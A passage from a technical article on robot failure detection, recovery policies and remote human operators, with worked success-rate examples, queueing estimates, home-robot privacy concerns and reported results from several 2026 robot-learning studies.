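- **Each operator has a separate group of robots.** If two operators share 20 robots and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait drops from a minute to 20 seconds. With 32 robots, it drops from four minutes to 1.8.

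Even half a minute of switching tasks has a large effect, so an engineer should time a few dozen real requests from the alert until the operator returns to other work, not just the time at the controls.

A longer wait also means that a robot should ask only when failure is more likely. Under the earlier rule for a single question, a half-minute question is worth asking once the risk of a failure that wastes ten minutes reaches 7%. A one-minute wait raises that threshold to 17%, and a four-minute wait raises it to 47%.

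### When many robots need help at once

All of these estimates assume that robots need help independently of one another, as Fleet-DAgger's simulations do. But robots in a fleet often run the same policy, so a new kind of packaging or a faulty software update can leave all of them needing help at the same time. A network failure or power cut would have a similar effect.

If all 16 robots stop at once, the average wait for the first round of help is 7.5 minutes and the last robot waits 15. Robots that have restarted keep sending their usual requests, so the operator needs about half an hour to clear the queue. With ten robots, clearing it takes about 14 minutes. If this happens once a month, it hardly changes the average number of requests per hour, so an engineer who plans from averages won't allow for it.

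Operators can check whether robots tend to fail together by looking at the times of past requests. If 16 robots fail independently and send an average of eight requests in ten minutes, they would send 16 or more in fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods. If such peaks are much more common, the failures probably have shared causes.

An engineer can plan for peaks in requests for help, for instance by having extra people on call. If ten robots send the same question, the software could combine the requests so that the operator answers once, although a wrong answer would affect all ten robots.

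### Remote help in warehouses and laundromats

Most published figures from businesses are self-reported. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two customers, Ultra and Weave, which use its π0.6 model and have people help their robots remotely. Ultra reports that a robot packed online orders at a customer's warehouse for a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy".

Ultra doesn't define that percentage. If it is the share of time without human control, the robot needed about 2.2 minutes of help per hour, or 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. An operator who was busy 80% of the time could then cover 22 such robots, if switching between them took no time and they failed independently. If it is the share of orders that needed no help, a robot packing 100 orders an hour would interrupt someone about four times an hour, but the length of each interruption is unknown. The figure also comes from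 a single shift that Ultra chose to show.

Weave's robots fold laundry, including at a San Francisco laundromat. Weave reports that interventions per full load fell by 50% after Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's initial training. Runs of two or more missed grasps in a row fell by 42%, which suggests many interventions followed repeated failures to pick up a garment. Weave doesn't report how long the interventions lasted, so it isn't clear whether the time people spent on them also halved.

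There is less evidence on operator fatigue. Ultra says π0.6's higher success rate means less fatigue for its remote team, but it gives no measurements. An engineer could look for fatigue by comparing operators' response times and mistakes at the start and end of a shift.

### Remote help in homes

Home robots in 2026 depend on people much more. Tau Robotics began offering humanoid cleaners to homes in San Francisco in late July for $30 an hour, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. One trained operator and the AI control each robot together for the whole visit, so each robot hour takes 60 minutes of human time even if the robot never requests help.

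CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that human operators still mostly decide where the robot vacuums. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029. Until then, the service saves the customer time but doesn't reduce the total amount of human labour.

Remote help also lets strangers see into people's homes. Tau's operators watch a live feed from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, though the company says it has disabled the microphones. Supervisors and support staff can see the footage if there is a complaint or a safety problem, and engineers and outside contractors also have access. Customers can't opt out of the recording. The company trains its models on the footage as recorded, including unblurred faces, according to its website as quoted by KTVU. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of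 California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the cameras could also capture personal items such as receipts and bills.

1X, which makes the home robot NEO, gives customers more control, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, published while NEO was available to pre-order. An employee takes over only during sessions the customer has scheduled, and the customer can end a session at any time. The robot's ears light up blue while an operator can see and hear the home, and customers can opt out of some data collection.

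Scheduled sessions suit chores that the robot can't do alone, but if a bowl slips halfway through a task, the robot has to contact someone without notice. It could first ask a person in the house, or send a remote operator a single image of the gripper and the bowl. A still image would expose less of the home than a live feed, but it might not show the operator what went wrong.

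## Testing the complete system

Researchers often test monitors, recovery policies and requests for help separately, but in a working robot each depends on the one before it. A recovery policy can't fix a failure that the monitor missed, and a person called too late may find a bowl already broken. Engineers therefore have to test the whole system and count how many tasks it finishes.

### One robot, 1,000 tasks

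Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks. Its base policy alone would complete 800 and fail 200. The monitor catches 160 of the failures and raises 80 false alarms in the good runs. Every alarm starts a recovery policy, which fixes 80 of the 160 failures. The robot calls a person for the other 80, and the person fixes 76. After 76 of the false alarms the robot carries on unharmed, but in 4 the recovery spoils a good run. The number of finished tasks is

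800 − 4 + 80 + 76 = 952

or 95.2%. Of the 48 remaining failures, the monitor missed 40, the person couldn't fix 4, and false alarms caused 4.

The table shows what happens if an engineer halves the errors of one part and leaves the other rates as they are.

| Change | Success | Tasks with human help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 80 |
| Base policy fails 100 tasks, not 200 | 97.4% | 40 |
| Monitor misses 10% of failures, not 20% | 97.2% | 90 |
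| Monitor raises 40 false alarms, not 80 | 95.4% | 80 |
| Recovery fixes 75% of caught failures, not 50% | 95.4% | 40 |
| People fix 97.5% of their cases, not 95% | 95.4% | 80 |

A better base policy or a monitor that misses fewer failures raises the success rate most. Better recovery hardly changes the success rate, but it halves the calls for help. If the robot had no recovery policy and sent every alarm to a person, success would still be 95.2%, provided people spoiled no runs that would have succeeded. However, people would get 240 calls instead of 80.

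The better setting for a failure monitor depends on how the robot responds to an alarm, which a test of detection alone leaves out. Liu and colleagues tested their monitor, ReAP, on 150 runs of OpenVLA, half of them failures. When either of the monitor's two parts could raise an alarm, it caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms. When both parts had to agree, it caught 41 failures with 6 false alarms. With the recovery policy above, which rescues half of the failures caught and spoils 5% of the good runs interrupted, the first setting would yield about ten more successful runs than the second. With a policy that rescues 10% and spoils 45%, it would yield about five fewer.

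### Definitions, curves and baselines

The engineer should decide what counts as success and what counts as help before the first run. Yu and Qiu count a trial as a success only if nobody intervened, which gives the robot above a success rate of 87.6%. Yuan and colleagues count correct calls for help separately, so correctly handing over an impossible task does not count as a success.

Tests of a complete system need to define recovery. In *FastHarness* (2026), the robot returned to its normal schedule after all 16 recoveries in one set of runs, but that doesn't mean it finished the task. In a clothes-folding run, the software checked the robot's progress 20 times without starting a recovery, and the task failed.

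A single success rate also doesn't show how much help the robot needed. The engineer can run the system at several thresholds for asking and plot the success rate against the share of tasks with help. To judge the curve, the engineer can compare it with the results of never asking, always asking, and asking at random at the same rate. For the robot above, suppose that a person who attends a task fixes 95% of the failures in it and does no harm.

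| Rule | Tasks with help | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 87.6% |
| Ask in random tasks | 8% | 88.5% |
| Ask when recovery has failed | 8% | 95.2% |
| Always ask | 100% | 99.4% |

A robot that asks at random would fall on a straight line between the first and last rows, and would need help in about 65% of tasks to reach 95.2%. A robot's distance above that line measures how well it chooses when to ask. KnowNo's sorting robot asked in 92% of trials, so it had little room to be selective.

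A monitor can do better than random alarms and still be useless. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors whose alarms stop a simulated robot and restart the task. One monitor was deliberately designed to be useless, raising an alarm when the robot was making progress, yet it scored better than random alarms in all four test sets. A fixed time limit is a harder baseline to beat. In one test, stopping every unfinished run at step 168 scored far better than following a monitor that measured progress.

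### Injected faults and small samples

The recovery policy of the robot above gets a real failure to fix in only 16% of tasks. Engineers can create more failures for testing by causing faults on purpose. *CARE* (2026) describes a protocol with 36 prepared failure states. Each method gets 100 trials for each combination of task and failure type, and all methods have the same starting states, target and time limit.

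On a real robot, an engineer could pull the bowl out of the gripper, remove an object from the planner's list, or block one camera. The engineer could also test faulty help by having the helper answer late or name the wrong bowl.

Tests rarely inject faults in the proportions in which they occur in use. Suppose the robot recovers from 90% of slipped bowls and 30% of tipped ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a recovery rate of 60%, but if four out of five real failures are tipped bowls, the rate in use will be 42%. The engineer should report the recovery rate for each fault separately and weight the results by how often each fault occurs in use.

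A recovery rate from a few cases needs an interval. Let k be the number of recoveries, n the number of opportunities and r = k/n. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For π0.5's 8 recoveries in 26 opportunities on the SO-101 arm, it runs from 17% to 50%. For SmolVLA's 1 in 31, it runs from 0.6% to 16%, whereas the simpler textbook formula, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), would start below zero. Getting within ten percentage points takes about 100 opportunities, or some 600 ordinary tasks for the robot above.

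The formula assumes that opportunities are independent, but a robot stuck in a loop can produce five of them in one run. Resampling whole runs or whole tasks accounts for this dependence. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues resampled by task instead of by run, the interval for one monitor's extra cost widened from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

Finally, the engineer should repeat the test in changed conditions, because a recovery that helps one policy can hurt another. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout each run and later restarted it from those points. They either let the policy continue immediately or first ran a short script that pauses, opens the gripper if it is closed, and backs the arm away. They called a failure recoverable if restarting from at least one saved point gave an estimated success rate of at least 50%. With a strong policy in altered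 scenes, 14 of 66 failures were recoverable by continuing immediately and 33 by running the script first. With a policy they had weakened by adding noise to its actions, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by continuing immediately, but only 41 by running the script first.

### From alarm to finished task

Several studies from 2026 measure what happens after a detector raises an alarm. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show the benefit of better detection most clearly in *CheckVLA*. Their world model predicts what the camera should see as the robot executes an action chunk. If the images differ too much from the prediction, the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk. They disturbed simulated household tasks and compared several detectors, each paired with the same repair method and set to a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The figures are percentages.

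| Detector | Failures caught in time | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| World model trained on shuffled actions | 37.9 | 31.0 |
| World model without actions | 48.6 | 35.2 |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| Probe on the policy's features | 68.6 | 43.7 |
| Full world model | 77.9 | 47.6 |

Raising timely detection by ten percentage points raised success by only about four, because a timely alarm doesn't guarantee a successful repair. In one group of undisturbed runs, where the policy seemed confident but the monitor indicated high risk, 76% were still recoverable in time and the repair rescued 31%.

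Across all the undisturbed runs in that test, the system raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%, but it spoiled 2.7% of the runs. Liu, Sun and colleagues also compared it with replanning at regular intervals, using almost the same number of policy calls. Using the monitor to time the replanning added 3.9 points, which is a fairer measure of the monitor's value than the full 7.5-point improvement.

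*VLA-Corrector* (2026) also reports better results for detection than for repair. Its learned verifier had a recall of 94.9%, but only 75% of the recoveries that followed its alarms succeeded. The verifier's precision was 61.1%, and an additional check before each recovery raised the share of justified triggers to 79.2%.

False alarms can cancel much of the benefit of recovery. In *MOON* (2026), a simulated robot that follows written directions switches to a recovery policy after an alarm. On one benchmark, the monitor raised an alarm in 56% of the runs that would have failed, and recovery saved 44% of those runs. But when a false alarm interrupted a run that would have succeeded, recovery made it fail 45% of the time. These figures imply that success rose from about 64% to 69%. If false alarms were as harmful in the 1,000-task example, they would spoil 36 runs instead of 4, and success would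 drop to 92.0%.

A robot can also respond to a predicted failure by handing control to a stronger policy. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) let SmolVLA control a simulated arm and switched to π0.5 when a probe predicted failure. SmolVLA alone failed 646 of 700 runs. Switching on an alarm rescued 10.1% of these, compared with 5.1% for random switches and 4.6% for switches that gave π0.5 the same amount of time but did not depend on the alarm. All versions started from the same states, and Chen decided in advance which comparisons to make and which results would lead him to abandon the claim, though the task set changed after a pilot. The probe's timing therefore roughly doubled the rescues. However, π0.5 alone succeeded about 95% of the time in the pilot, so a user who can run it throughout would do far better without the probe.

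The least favourable results come from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. They let an alarm end the run and start a new attempt, and measured the average cost of a completed task in units of one reset. A typical successful run costs 0.1 units. Stopping a failing run early saves some time, while a false alarm wastes a reset and a new attempt. The alarm therefore pays only if its false-alarm rate is below

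f\* = p/(1 − p) × d × s/k

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures detected, s the average saving per detected failure and k the average cost of a false alarm. With OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, p was 13.7% and the progress monitor detected 88% of failures. It saved about 0.09 units per failure, and a false alarm cost about 1.24. This gives a limit of 1.0%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford only about 3%.

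Judged by five common measures of detection and timing, the real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons. However, none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set had a lower cost than never intervening. Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but didn't produce a clear benefit with the strong policies. With weakened policies that failed more often, one type of monitor reduced costs in three of six tests.

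These results depend on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so stopping early could save only time. An alarm that prevents a broken bowl or a fire would be far more useful. The time limit also makes detectors look better than they are, because counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues scored the progress monitor only on the early part of each run, its ROC-AUC fell from 98% to 64%.

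### Simulated and real helpers

Many tests, including CollabVLA's, replace the human helper with software that always answers, usually correctly. Real people are less dependable. In Tellex and colleagues' furniture experiment, they fulfilled only about three quarters of the robots' requests in time. Scripted answers can also be unrealistically clear. Pathak and Krishna's robot did much worse when its helper only hinted at the cause of a failure.

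Fleet-DAgger allows a rough comparison between simulated and human supervisors. Its lead was large in simulation but small when two of the researchers supervised real robot arms. The robots and the task also changed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of using real people. Researchers who supervise their own robots also know them better than a customer would.

An engineer who tests with a perfect simulated helper may remove a useful part of the system. In the 1,000-task example, a helper who fixes every failure brings success to 95.6% with the recovery policy and 96.0% without it, so recovery looks harmful. If people fix only 75% of the failures they are called about, which is about the share of requests that Tellex's participants fulfilled, success is 93.6% with recovery and 92.0% without it. An engineer can avoid this mistake by timing and checking a few dozen answers from people who have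 never used the robot, then giving the simulated helper the same delays and errors.
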